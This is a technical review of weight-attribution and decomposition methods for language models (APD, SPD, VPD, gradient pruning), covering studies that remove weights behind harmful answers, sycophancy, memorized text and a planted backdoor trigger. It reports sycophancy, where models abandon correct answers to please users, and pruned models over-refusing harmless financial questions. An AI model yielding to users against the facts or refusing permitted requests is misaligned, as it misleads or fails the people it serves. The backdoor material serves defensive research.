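In an online discussion of the method, a reader asked whether the researchers had compared the gradient scores with the effects of ablating components. The researchers replied that in earlier versions they had calculated the scores by ablating components one by one, and had noticed little difference. They still expected plain gradients to fall short in larger models or other architectures, and planned to try integrated gradients or, more likely, trained masks.

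Another reader was more confident because, in their experience, gradient scores were almost identical to the results of ablation, especially with integrated gradients. This reader cited results for Mamba, a language model design without attention, and had seen the same in transformers. The first reader still worried that a method that ignores saturated attention would miss what a network has learned to do most reliably. Neither could say how often the problem arises in current language models, though Kramár and colleagues had found cases of it in Pythia.

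The early comparison is weak evidence about gradients in general. Braun and colleagues made it mostly on a network whose weights they had set by hand to compute four wave-like functions, each with its own ten neurons. The network has no attention, so the comparison did not test gradients where attention saturates. APD was also so sensitive to its settings on this network that they describe the decomposition they present as cherry-picked, so a moderate difference between the two kinds of score could easily have been missed. Single ablations and gradients also both overlook redundant pairs. For example, both give a and b no importance in min(1, a + b) when a = b = 1, although removing both would change the output.

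### Learning what can be removed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient scores with values learned from ablation. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one. Each subcomponent responds to a single direction in the matrix's input and writes a single direction in its output, so it takes much less memory than an APD component, which is as large as the whole network. For each input, SPD does the following:

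1. A small trained network predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, called its causal importance.
2. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask m = g + (1 − g)·r.
3. It runs the network with the masked subcomponents and measures how far the output has moved from the original.
4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions to reduce that difference, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

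A subcomponent with causal importance g = 1 always stays whole, and one with g = 0 can lose any fraction of its strength, up to all of it. If g = 0.95, the network should tolerate losing up to 5% of the subcomponent. Causal importance therefore measures how much of a subcomponent the network can do without on a given input. It doesn't estimate how much the output would change if the whole subcomponent were removed, so it can't replace the first-order estimate of that change.

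In the redundant pair, the masked output is min(1, m_a + m_b). It stays at 1 for every permitted mask only if the two causal importances add up to at least 1. If the penalty is lower for one large value than for two medium ones, the best solution gives one weight an importance of 1 and the other 0. This correctly reflects that the network needs one of the two weights, though the choice between them is arbitrary. Relatedly, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a component can count as important under their definition even if the network could compensate for losing it.

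SPD still trains by gradient descent, but it computes the gradients on partly ablated networks. For the saturated sigmoid with w = 8, a mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 brings the weight below 4 half the time, so some of the gradients are computed on the steep part of the curve, which the first-order estimate misses.

On the toy model of superposition, as the network with squeezed inputs is known, SPD removed nearly all of the shrinkage:

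| Network | Method | Average cosine to true columns | Length relative to true columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD also worked on networks where APD failed. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an extra matrix that passes the two squeezed numbers on unchanged, SPD found the expected seven subcomponents, five for the inputs and two for the extra matrix. It also decomposed a network that spreads its computation over three layers, whereas APD had struggled beyond two. The results for the multi-layer networks depended on the random starting values.

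### Choosing the worst ablation

Random masks test whether a typical ablation preserves the output, but the worst ablation can be far more damaging. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant contribute to an output, with 50 adding 0.1 each and 50 subtracting 0.1 each, for a total of zero. Random masks typically shift the total by about 0.3, because most of the contributions still cancel. Removing all the negative contributions and keeping the positive ones shifts it by 5.

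Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that decompositions trained only on random masks failed under ablations of this kind. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds an adversary, which searches for values of r that make the output as wrong as possible. The adversary can ablate only what the causal importances allow, so a large error shows that the decomposition has labelled something as removable when it is not.

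Letting the adversary choose r separately for each passage would make the test too strict. Networks that pack many computations into few neurons contain a lot of small, accidental interference, and the adversary could make it add up, as in the example of 100 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every passage in a batch. Values that exploit accidental interference in one passage then gain little on the others, but a consistent flaw in the decomposition still shows up.

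The adversary follows gradients, so it can miss mistakes too. Take min(1, a + b + …) with ten weights of 1, and suppose a decomposition wrongly marks all ten as unimportant. Ten random masks add up to less than 1 only about once in 3.6 million draws, so random ablation would almost never reveal the mistake. The worst ablation removes all ten weights and takes the output from 1 to 0. But if the adversary starts where the masks add up to more than 1, its gradient is zero and can't lead it to that ablation.

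### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The published dimensions of the network that predicts causal importance imply about 540 million weights, which makes it much larger than the model itself.

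With random masks, the model's average loss per token rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original had reached after 27% of its training. The adversary did more damage the longer it searched, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and masked predictions rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible ablation, but they expect much greater robustness to be achievable.

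They also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping the subcomponents fixed, they retrained the causal importances to retain only what this one prediction needs. When they included adversarial ablation in this step, 150 subcomponents remained. When they used the causal importances themselves as the masks, with no random or adversarial variation, only six remained. The table gives the probability of "her" when each set is tested with three kinds of mask:

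| Mask | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Causal importances themselves | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents look like a complete explanation under the first two tests. They form two plausible paths, one carrying the fact that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb "lost". They are enough to produce "her", but they don't include the parts that suppress competing predictions, so the adversary can make those predictions reappear. A set of 14 that the researchers chose using random masks failed the adversarial test just as badly. Even the set of 150 lost about a quarter of the original probability, so it leaves out some of the computation.

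"Her" also gets a much higher probability in the first two tests than in the original model. This calls for caution because removing parts that favour other words can make a prediction look better supported than it is. Any study that judges a small set of weights only by whether it preserves the right answer runs the same risk.

After another prompt, "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the subcomponents they had found for this prediction in the output matrix of one attention layer. In the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. In the reduced model, it fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed near 1.000 with the causal importances as masks. Only the adversarial result roughly matched the effect of removal on the original model.

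The subcomponents differ between runs that start from different random values. The average cosine similarity between each subcomponent and its closest match in the other run was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Before claiming that a particular subcomponent holds a piece of knowledge, a researcher would therefore need to check that the result holds in a second run.

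### How much the gradients were to blame

SPD differs from APD in several ways, and the published comparison changes them all together. Bushnaq and colleagues offer four reasons for the improvement, as hypotheses:

- SPD doesn't need the number of active components, k, to which APD was very sensitive.
- Training adjusts every subcomponent on every input, whereas APD adjusted only the selected ones.
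- SPD has no penalty for complexity, which had competed with the requirement that the components add up to the original weights.
- SPD doesn't rely on first-order estimates, which can select the wrong components and then train them on the wrong inputs.

The clearest measured differences between APD and SPD seem to come from changes other than replacing gradients with trained masks. Bushnaq and colleagues link the shrinkage to the complexity penalty. In the network with 100 functions, APD split the second weight matrix into about 100 components, whereas SPD treated it as a single unit. They consider SPD's result correct and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k. None of the toy networks contains attention, so the failure that most worried Braun and colleagues could not have occurred in them. The strongest sign that the gradients mattered is that APD worked on the five-input network only after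 the researchers changed where they computed the gradients.

SPD replaces an estimate with a measurement, but it also removes many subcomponents together. Its causal importances therefore reflect interactions that even exact measurements of single ablations miss. Some of SPD's advantage may come from testing combinations, as with Shah and colleagues' COAR, rather than from avoiding the linear approximation.

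SPD had already dropped gradient scores, so dropping them can't explain any improvement from SPD to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues isolated the effect of one other change, the adversary, by training two decompositions that differed only in whether they used it. The adversarial version had a lower loss, especially when the masks came close to removing the unimportant subcomponents completely. VPD also added a penalty on subcomponents that are active too often and used a much larger network to predict causal importance.

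VPD still uses gradients to trace how one subcomponent influences another. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply the first subcomponent's activation by a derivative and by its causal importance, and they warn that this can underestimate effects that pass through saturated attention. Their finished decomposition would allow a cleaner test of how well gradients predict the effect of removing weights. Researchers could score its subcomponents with APD's formula, ablate them singly and in groups, and see whether the gradient or the causal importance better identifies the ones the model depends on.

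## Weights behind harmful answers and sycophancy in chat models

Two studies from 2026 use first-order scores to choose individual weights in chat models, then set those weights to zero and measure how the models' behaviour changes. The models are roughly 100 to 500 times larger than the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. In April, Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers. In October, Shapira and colleagues adapted the method to sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user seems to believe a wrong one. Removing the weights clearly reduced the target behaviour in both studies, but it also had side effects.

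### Two scores for every weight

A weight that helps a model write harmful answers may also help it write anything else. Orgad and colleagues therefore score every weight twice:

1. They take 412 harmful requests with harmful answers, and average each weight's signed first-order estimate for the loss on those answers. A high score predicts that removing the weight will make the answers less likely.
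2. They take 412 ordinary instructions with answers, leaving out anything related to safety, and score each weight by absolute value, as SNIP does.
3. They list the weights with the highest scores on the harmful answers, then strike out any that also rank near the top on the ordinary instructions.
4. They set all the weights left on the list to zero at once and test the model.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the first list held 0.004% of the weights and the protected list 0.07%. The researchers removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, so most of the Llama weights that scored highest on harmful answers must also have scored highly enough on ordinary answers to be on the protected list.

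Orgad and colleagues used both gradients and testing to choose the final set of weights. They tried removing lists of different lengths and kept the lengths that best reduced harmful answers to a separate group of requests without losing much accuracy on trivia questions. The selection worked much better when the scored text lacked the markers that normally show a chat model who is speaking. The researchers suspect that, when the markers are included, the scores favour weights that merely process the format.

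### Harmful answers after the removal

A classifier rated each answer from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (a harmful reply with specific, usable content). For the tests in the table, the researchers disabled the models' refusals, so a low score means the model was less able to write the answer. The table shows the largest reduction in score they achieved while the models lost at most 5 or 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

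| Model | Harmfulness before removal | Reduction, losing at most 5 points | Reduction, losing at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 12.2% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after training on example answers | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after training on preferred answers | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |

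The method worked poorly on Mistral, which had no explicit safety training. OLMo's developers publish versions from each stage of training, and the method began to work well on OLMo after the stage that trains the model to favor some answers over others. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. They add that only a controlled training experiment could distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general.

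These are the best results from many settings, on requests from the same collection as the scored examples. The researchers also tested one fixed set of weights per model on requests from a different collection, again with refusals disabled. Removing the weights lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. After removal, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.13 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.46. A good deal of the behaviour remained in two of the three models.

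Other abilities declined slightly. Llama's accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a group of standard language tests fell from 63% to 58%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost about four points on each. Instruction following declined most, partly because the models had become too cautious. Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The same Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but apologized first 73% of the time.

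The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though less reliably. Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful after the removal, up from 2%. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the knowledge behind them must have survived.

Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech. The sets chosen for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with a set chosen for trivia. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The current title describes the mechanism only as shared across harm types, which better fits the partial overlap.

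### Random and next-ranked weights

Removing any set of weights might do some damage, so Orgad and colleagues also removed random weights, drawing as many from each weight matrix as the method had selected there, with nearly the same distribution of sizes. In three separate draws, removing these had almost no effect on harmful answers or on anything else. The two sets had weights of similar size, so the useful information must have come from the gradient. This was a weak control, though, because removing so few random weights from a large model rarely does anything.

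In a stricter control based on the same scores, the researchers kept the top-ranked weights and removed a similar number of the next-ranked ones. This reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was small in Llama and large in both Qwen models. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following.

This control supports the ranking, since the higher-ranked group had the larger effect in every model. It also shows that weights outside the chosen set contribute to the behaviour.

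Another experiment shows that the chosen weights interact strongly. Orgad and colleagues removed only those in the first half of the layers, or only those in the second half. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the harmfulness score was 0.70 without the first group, 0.63 without the second, and 0.13 without either. If the two effects added up, the original score would have been 0.70 + 0.63 − 0.13 = 1.20, but the scale ends at 1. Removing both groups therefore lowered the score by more than the sum of the separate reductions, as with the redundant weights in min(1, a + b). Some of the excess may come from the classifier, whose ratings needn't change in proportion to the model's loss.

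### Factual knowledge as a comparison

Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to factual knowledge, to check whether it could separate any ability from the rest of a model. They scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and, as before, tried many list lengths. In all three models, removing enough weights to lower trivia accuracy also lowered the ability to write harmful answers roughly in proportion. They infer that factual recall depends on weights that also support much else.

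That reading is plausible, but the search could have failed even if a separable set exists. First-order scores may have been less accurate for this target. The experiment also looked for weights behind 1,000 unrelated facts at once. Those weights are probably used for any factual answer, whereas a single fact might depend on a few weights of its own. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that the success with harmful answers will carry over to knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether particular facts are stored in specific weights.

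### Removing 1,000 weights to reduce sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues collected 512 cases each from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in which the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then changed its answer after the user suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one. Their preservation examples were 256 ordinary instructions and 256 factual questions with no user comment. In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest absolute scores on these examples, about 350,000 in total for Llama. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining weights to set to zero.

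Before choosing the weights, they replaced each signed score with its rank within its own matrix, so that matrices with large scores could not dominate. As a result, the number of weights chosen from each matrix is roughly proportional to its size. About eight come from each of Llama's 96 feed-forward matrices, even if all the scores in a matrix are tiny. Some of the 1,000 weights may therefore have little to do with sycophancy.

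The table shows how often each model gave in to the user on new questions, in per cent:

| What the user does | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a comment worded as in the scored examples | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Says they want a particular answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| Pushes back after the model answers | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
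| Gives an argument for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Removing 1,000 random weights, matched by matrix and size, changed none of these figures by more than half a point. The targeted removal also worked on questions from a different source. However, it left a lot of sycophancy in place. On Llama, a written instruction to check the user's claims before agreeing did better than the removal in every row but the last, lowering the first figure to 21.8%. But the instruction also cut Llama's trivia accuracy from 62.4% to 37.2%, while the removal left it at 61.6%. On Qwen, the instruction did worse than the removal in every row, though it still lowered the second figure from 73.6% to 41.8%.

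Most other abilities changed little. The largest losses were 3.2 points on science questions for Llama and 3.7 points on a programming test for Qwen.

### The loss of useful updating

A model should change its answer when a reliable source corrects it. Shapira and colleagues tested this with statements attributed to experts, textbooks and other trustworthy sources, none of which had appeared in the examples used for scoring. They measured how much an answer's log-odds changed, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability and the combined probability of all the other options.

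Measured by log-odds, the removal weakened Llama's response to good corrections more than its response to bad suggestions, while Qwen showed the opposite pattern. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the correct answer, that answer's log-odds rose by 6.14 before the removal and by 2.86 after it, a drop of more than half. In Qwen, the rise shrank by a quarter, from 24.86 to 18.72. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the rise in that answer's log-odds shrank by about a third in Llama, from 5.59 to 3.63, and by over 40% in Qwen, from 16.37 to 9.42.

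The pruned models could still learn from context in other ways. They inferred the meanings of arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", from examples about as well as before pruning. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy and useful updating depend partly on the same weights.

The experiment doesn't show that the two are inseparable, because the method can protect only what the preservation examples contain, and they included no useful updating. The same limit may explain why Orgad and colleagues' models became reluctant to give harmless financial advice, since the ordinary instructions used for preservation excluded everything related to safety. Adding examples of useful updating and harmless financial advice would show whether removing a different set of weights could avoid the side effects.

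### Choosing the weights again

Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with new samples of examples to see whether it would pick the same weights. On average, two selections shared 69.9% of their weights in Qwen and 84.7% in Llama. A selection based on reliable sources instead of users shared 30.2% of its weights with the original selection in Qwen and 38.8% in Llama. A selection based on trivia questions shared only 0.7% and 1.0%.

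Two random selections of 1,000 weights from 7 billion would almost never share even one, so the choice of weights clearly reflects the model and the behaviour. But repeatable scores can still be wrong, because a weight that matters but has a gradient near zero due to saturation will get a low score on every sample. The overlap shows that 512 examples are enough for a fairly stable ranking, but not whether the ranking matches the effects of removal.

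### A working set and accurate scores

Both studies removed the chosen weights and measured the result, so their evidence that these weights matter doesn't depend on the linear approximation. This shows that the set as a whole supports the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues call the set necessary but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights does not work at all. Neither study tested the weights one at a time, so the results don't show whether each weight is necessary.

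Suppose a method removes the two highest-scoring weights of the three below, and the effects of removal add up:

| Weight | First-order estimate | Measured effect | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.40 | Yes |
| B | +0.08 | 0 | Yes |
| C | +0.01 | +0.50 | No |

The removal raises the loss by 0.40, so the experiment succeeds even though the estimate for A is four times too small, B has no effect, and the method misses C, the most important weight. A comparison with randomly chosen weights would not reveal these errors, because removing most weights has no effect.

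One reason to expect such errors is that the scores depend on the model's confidence in its answer. If the model gives its chosen option a probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that option's logit is p − 1, which is −0.4 at a probability of 60% and −0.001 at 99.9%. The cases in which the model gave in most confidently may therefore contribute least to the average.

Measured effects can have a similar problem. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated attention heads in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning was written, the final answer was almost certain, with a loss below 0.004 in all four models. Mishra chose which heads to remove from two 1.5-billion-parameter models using each head's effect on either the answer loss or the loss over the reasoning. Accuracy on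 school maths problems was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when the choice was based on the answer loss.

Removing many weights at once also introduces errors. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out the cross terms of the Hessian, so the scores can misjudge the joint effect of weights that partly duplicate each other or matter only together. Removing only 1,000 weights keeps the second-order error small if the loss curves steeply in just a few directions that each involve a great many weights. For example, if a steep direction involves a million weights equally and the ablation removes 1,000 of them, the error can be a thousand times smaller than if the direction involved only those 1,000. Shapira and colleagues did not measure whether the steep directions in their models are spread out in this way.

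Mishra tested whether the effects of ablating neurons one at a time predict the effect of ablating them together, using feed-forward neurons in one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the measured effect of ablating each group with the sum of its members' individually measured effects. The sum was negative for every group, but ablating the group raised the loss in 90% of cases. The joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Because the sums used measured effects, even perfect first-order estimates of the single effects would have added up to the wrong sign for most groups.

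Mishra attributes the disagreement to effects that cancel, but rounding error could explain part of it. The typical effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, well below 0.0001, Mishra's estimate of the smallest effect that could be measured reliably. If every ablation is compared with the same run of the intact model, a small error in that run shifts all 100 differences equally, so their sum contains 100 times the error. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100. The effects of single neurons were thus too small to measure well, so their sum is a doubtful benchmark.

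Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues compare the change in loss that their scores predict with the actual change from removing the weights. Shapira and colleagues do derive the predicted change for the whole set, its group total. Checking it would take one run of the original model and one of the pruned model on each of the 512 examples. Removing each of the 1,000 weights separately would take 512,000 runs, or about 85 minutes at a hundred runs a second. Those runs might need extra numerical precision, because rounding could otherwise hide the effects.

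Removing random subsets of the 1,000 weights would also test how well the scores predict joint effects, as *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* did with image filters. Finding important weights that the scores missed would require removing some of the billions of weights with low scores.

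## Memorized text and personal data: testing scores against known locations

Orgad et al. and Shapira et al. showed that the weights they removed mattered. But they had no independent list of the weights behind harmful answers or sycophancy, so they couldn't check which weights their scores had missed. Memorized text allows a stricter test, because researchers can train a new sentence into weights they chose beforehand and then check whether a score identifies those weights.

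### A memorized token has almost no loss

Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens and gives the right one probability p = 0.999. The gap m between the two tokens' logits is ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.91, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = 0.001. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − p) = −0.001.

Removing everything that produces the gap reduces m from 6.91 to 0, so the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 6.91 × 0.001 = 0.0069. The loss actually rises by 0.692, to ln 2, because each token then has a probability of one half. The estimate is 100 times too small because the sigmoid is saturated, as before, but this time at the last step of the model. The error grows as the model learns the text better.

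The ranking of weights for a single token can still be correct, because every weight's derivative contains the same factor, 1 − p. If three weights add 4, 2 and 0.9 to the gap, the estimated effects of removing each one are 0.004, 0.002 and 0.0009, while the measured effects are 0.052, 0.0064 and 0.0015. The order is right, although the first estimate is 13 times too small.

Averaging over a passage is riskier because the factor differs from token to token. In the table, weight A produces the whole gap for a memorized token, and weight B produces the whole gap for a token that the model barely prefers:

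| Weight | Probability of the right token | Estimated rise in loss | Measured rise in loss | Fall in score gap, estimated and measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.0069 | 0.692 | 6.91 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.41 |

Removing A does nearly four times as much damage as removing B, but B's estimate is 23 times larger. Averaging the estimates over text therefore favors weights that support poorly memorized tokens. Using the gap between the output scores as the metric fixes this, as the last column shows. Its gradient doesn't contain the factor 1 − p, so A correctly ranks first. Using the probability instead of the loss doesn't help, because its derivative with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), also about 0.001. The estimates for the gap are exact here only because the gap is the sum of the weights' contributions. In a real model, saturation in earlier layers can still distort these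 estimates.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that the gradients of the loss in GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, were larger for paragraphs the model had not memorized, because it gave those a lower probability. They counted a paragraph as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

Stoehr and colleagues then tried a contrastive score, which combines the loss on memorized paragraphs with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other paragraphs. In the original model that penalty is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. The scores therefore contain no information about which weights matter for predicting the other paragraphs. This would explain why they looked much like the scores from the loss alone.

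### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking a gradient score against another attribution method is circular, since agreement between the two doesn't show that either is right. For example, gradients and single ablations both miss the redundant pair in min(1, a + b). Planting avoids this circularity because researchers fix the location before training the model on the text.

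Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, taught language models 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had not already learned these sentences because their training text was all released before 2021. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05. A localization method then had to identify those neurons from the trained model.

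They compared five methods:

- Measured removal sets each neuron to zero in turn and records the rise in loss on the text.
- Integrated gradients raise one layer's activations from zero to their normal values and average the gradient of the right token's probability along the way.
- Activation size multiplies each neuron's activation by the length of its list of outgoing weights, and needs no gradient.
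- Slimming and Hard Concrete both train a mask, a multiplier for every neuron. Training keeps the loss on the text low while pushing the multipliers towards zero.

A second test used passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, 105 from GPT-2 XL and 505 from each of two Pythia models. Nobody knows where the models store these passages, so Chang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring neurons for one passage and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly and how accurately it predicted the other memorized passages.

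The table gives results for two models. In the planted test, the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons, and each method selected 0.1% of the neurons in every layer. In the deletion test, the researchers removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | Planted neurons found (%): GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points): GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Accuracy lost on other passages (points): GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B |
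|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 | 48.5 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 35.4 | 48.3 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Measured removal | 14.3 | 16.5 | 46.1 | 25.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 18.0 | 40.8 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Activation size | 7.5 | 21.6 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Every method did far better than chance, but integrated gradients missed more than 80% of the planted neurons in both models. Exact removal of single neurons did about as badly, so gradient error can't be the main reason for the misses. The trained masks did much better, which Chang and colleagues attribute to masking many neurons at once instead of judging each alone. None of the five methods is the plain first-order estimate, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

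Both kinds of single-neuron score worked better when a sentence was stored in fewer neurons. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the smallest GPT-2's neurons, or 37, integrated gradients found 53.5% of those neurons. When it was stored in 1%, or about 370, they found 20.5%.

Ranking neurons across the whole model instead of within each layer also made a large difference. On GPT-2 XL, it reduced the share of planted neurons that integrated gradients found from 13.8% to 2.5%. All the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the lowest layers, but Chang and colleagues had planted the sentences across all layers.

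The trained masks were also much faster. On one passage in Pythia 6.9B, Slimming took about 12 seconds and Hard Concrete about a minute, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients and 8.5 hours for measured removal. Integrated gradients used 20 steps for each layer and each predicted token, or about 31,000 in all for 48 tokens and 32 layers. Raising the 20 steps to as many as 300 didn't improve the results.

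### Why the two tests can disagree

The two tests rank the methods nearly consistently for GPT-2 XL, but not for the Pythia models with sentences planted in 0.1% of the neurons. In those Pythia models, activation size found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did, but removing the neurons it chose damaged recall of the target passage less. Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two tests rank the methods consistently.

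The tests measure different things. The planted test counts every neuron that training changed, including any that the model doesn't need to reproduce the sentence, a weakness that Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The deletion test counts damage from any cause, so a neuron that helps the model read the prompt can score well without storing any of the passage.

Zero is also an awkward reference value for finding planted text, because the score reflects the weight's whole value and not just the planted change. Suppose planting moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is −2. The first-order estimate for removing the weight is +1.02, but only 0.02 of that comes from the planted change. An untouched weight of 0.60 with the same derivative gets +1.20 and ranks higher. Isolating the planted part requires comparing the weight with its earlier value, as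 *Weight Patching* does with two versions of a model. For text learned during ordinary training, there is usually no copy of the model from just before it learned the passage.

The deletion test also showed that the selected neurons are rarely specific to one passage. Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete chose for one mailing address in GPT-2 XL also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and a small set of neurons affected its recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The test doesn't show whether the method failed to find neurons specific to each passage or the model stores related passages in shared neurons.

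The passages were also spread across layers. Removing about 300 neurons from across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased more of a passage than removing the same number from any single layer except the lowest ones, where removal also erased the other passages. These experiments covered only feed-forward neurons. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) studies attention instead, because reciting a passage depends on links between its beginning and its continuation.

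### Memorized labels in image classifiers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found evidence of much more concentrated storage in image classifiers. They trained the networks on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, so a network could fit the mislabelled examples only by memorizing them. For each example, they used a gradient to find the most important unit and set that unit to zero, then repeated both steps with a new gradient until the prediction changed. In a small residual network, this required zeroing an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled example and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one.

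Their procedure avoids two of the problems above. It ranks units for one example at a time, so the factor 1 − p matters less, and it recomputes the gradient after each removal, so it can find a backup once the main unit is gone. It also tests each choice by removing the unit.

But a small number of units doesn't show that the label is stored only in those units. A mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so the rest of the network pushes the prediction towards the correct class, and a small disturbance may change the prediction. The average of 5.1 measures how fragile the memorized answer is, and other units may also help produce it.

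In another experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its untrained weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled examples, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorized, although the retraining had not included them. The other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce those labels, which shows how redundantly a network can store them. The gradient search also selected units scattered over many layers, in much the same pattern for mislabelled and correctly labelled examples.

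The researchers could also choose in advance which units would be used for memorization. They reserved some units for general use and gave each training example a few extra units that were active only for that example. After training on small colour photographs, removing all the extra units cut accuracy on the mislabelled training examples from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training examples fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

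### Removing a planted trigger

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, trained small models on text with known additions, then removed neurons or weights chosen in several ways. One addition was a backdoor, a trigger after which the model should repeat a fixed token. The table shows how often two four-layer models still obeyed the trigger, with accuracy on number sequences for one and perplexity on ordinary text for the other:

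| How the removed parts were chosen | Number model: triggers obeyed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Text model: triggers obeyed (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 99.5 | 97.0 | 100 | 63.2 |
| Measured removal of single neurons | 99.5 | 97.0 | 100 | 63.0 |
| Integrated gradients for neurons | 0 | 95.5 | 100 | 63.1 |
| Weights with the largest gradients in each layer | 28.0 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 190.0 |
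| Second-order scores for weights | 49.1 | 76.1 | 100 | 63.1 |
| Trained mask that protects other text | 0 | 96.8 | 0 | 71.9 |

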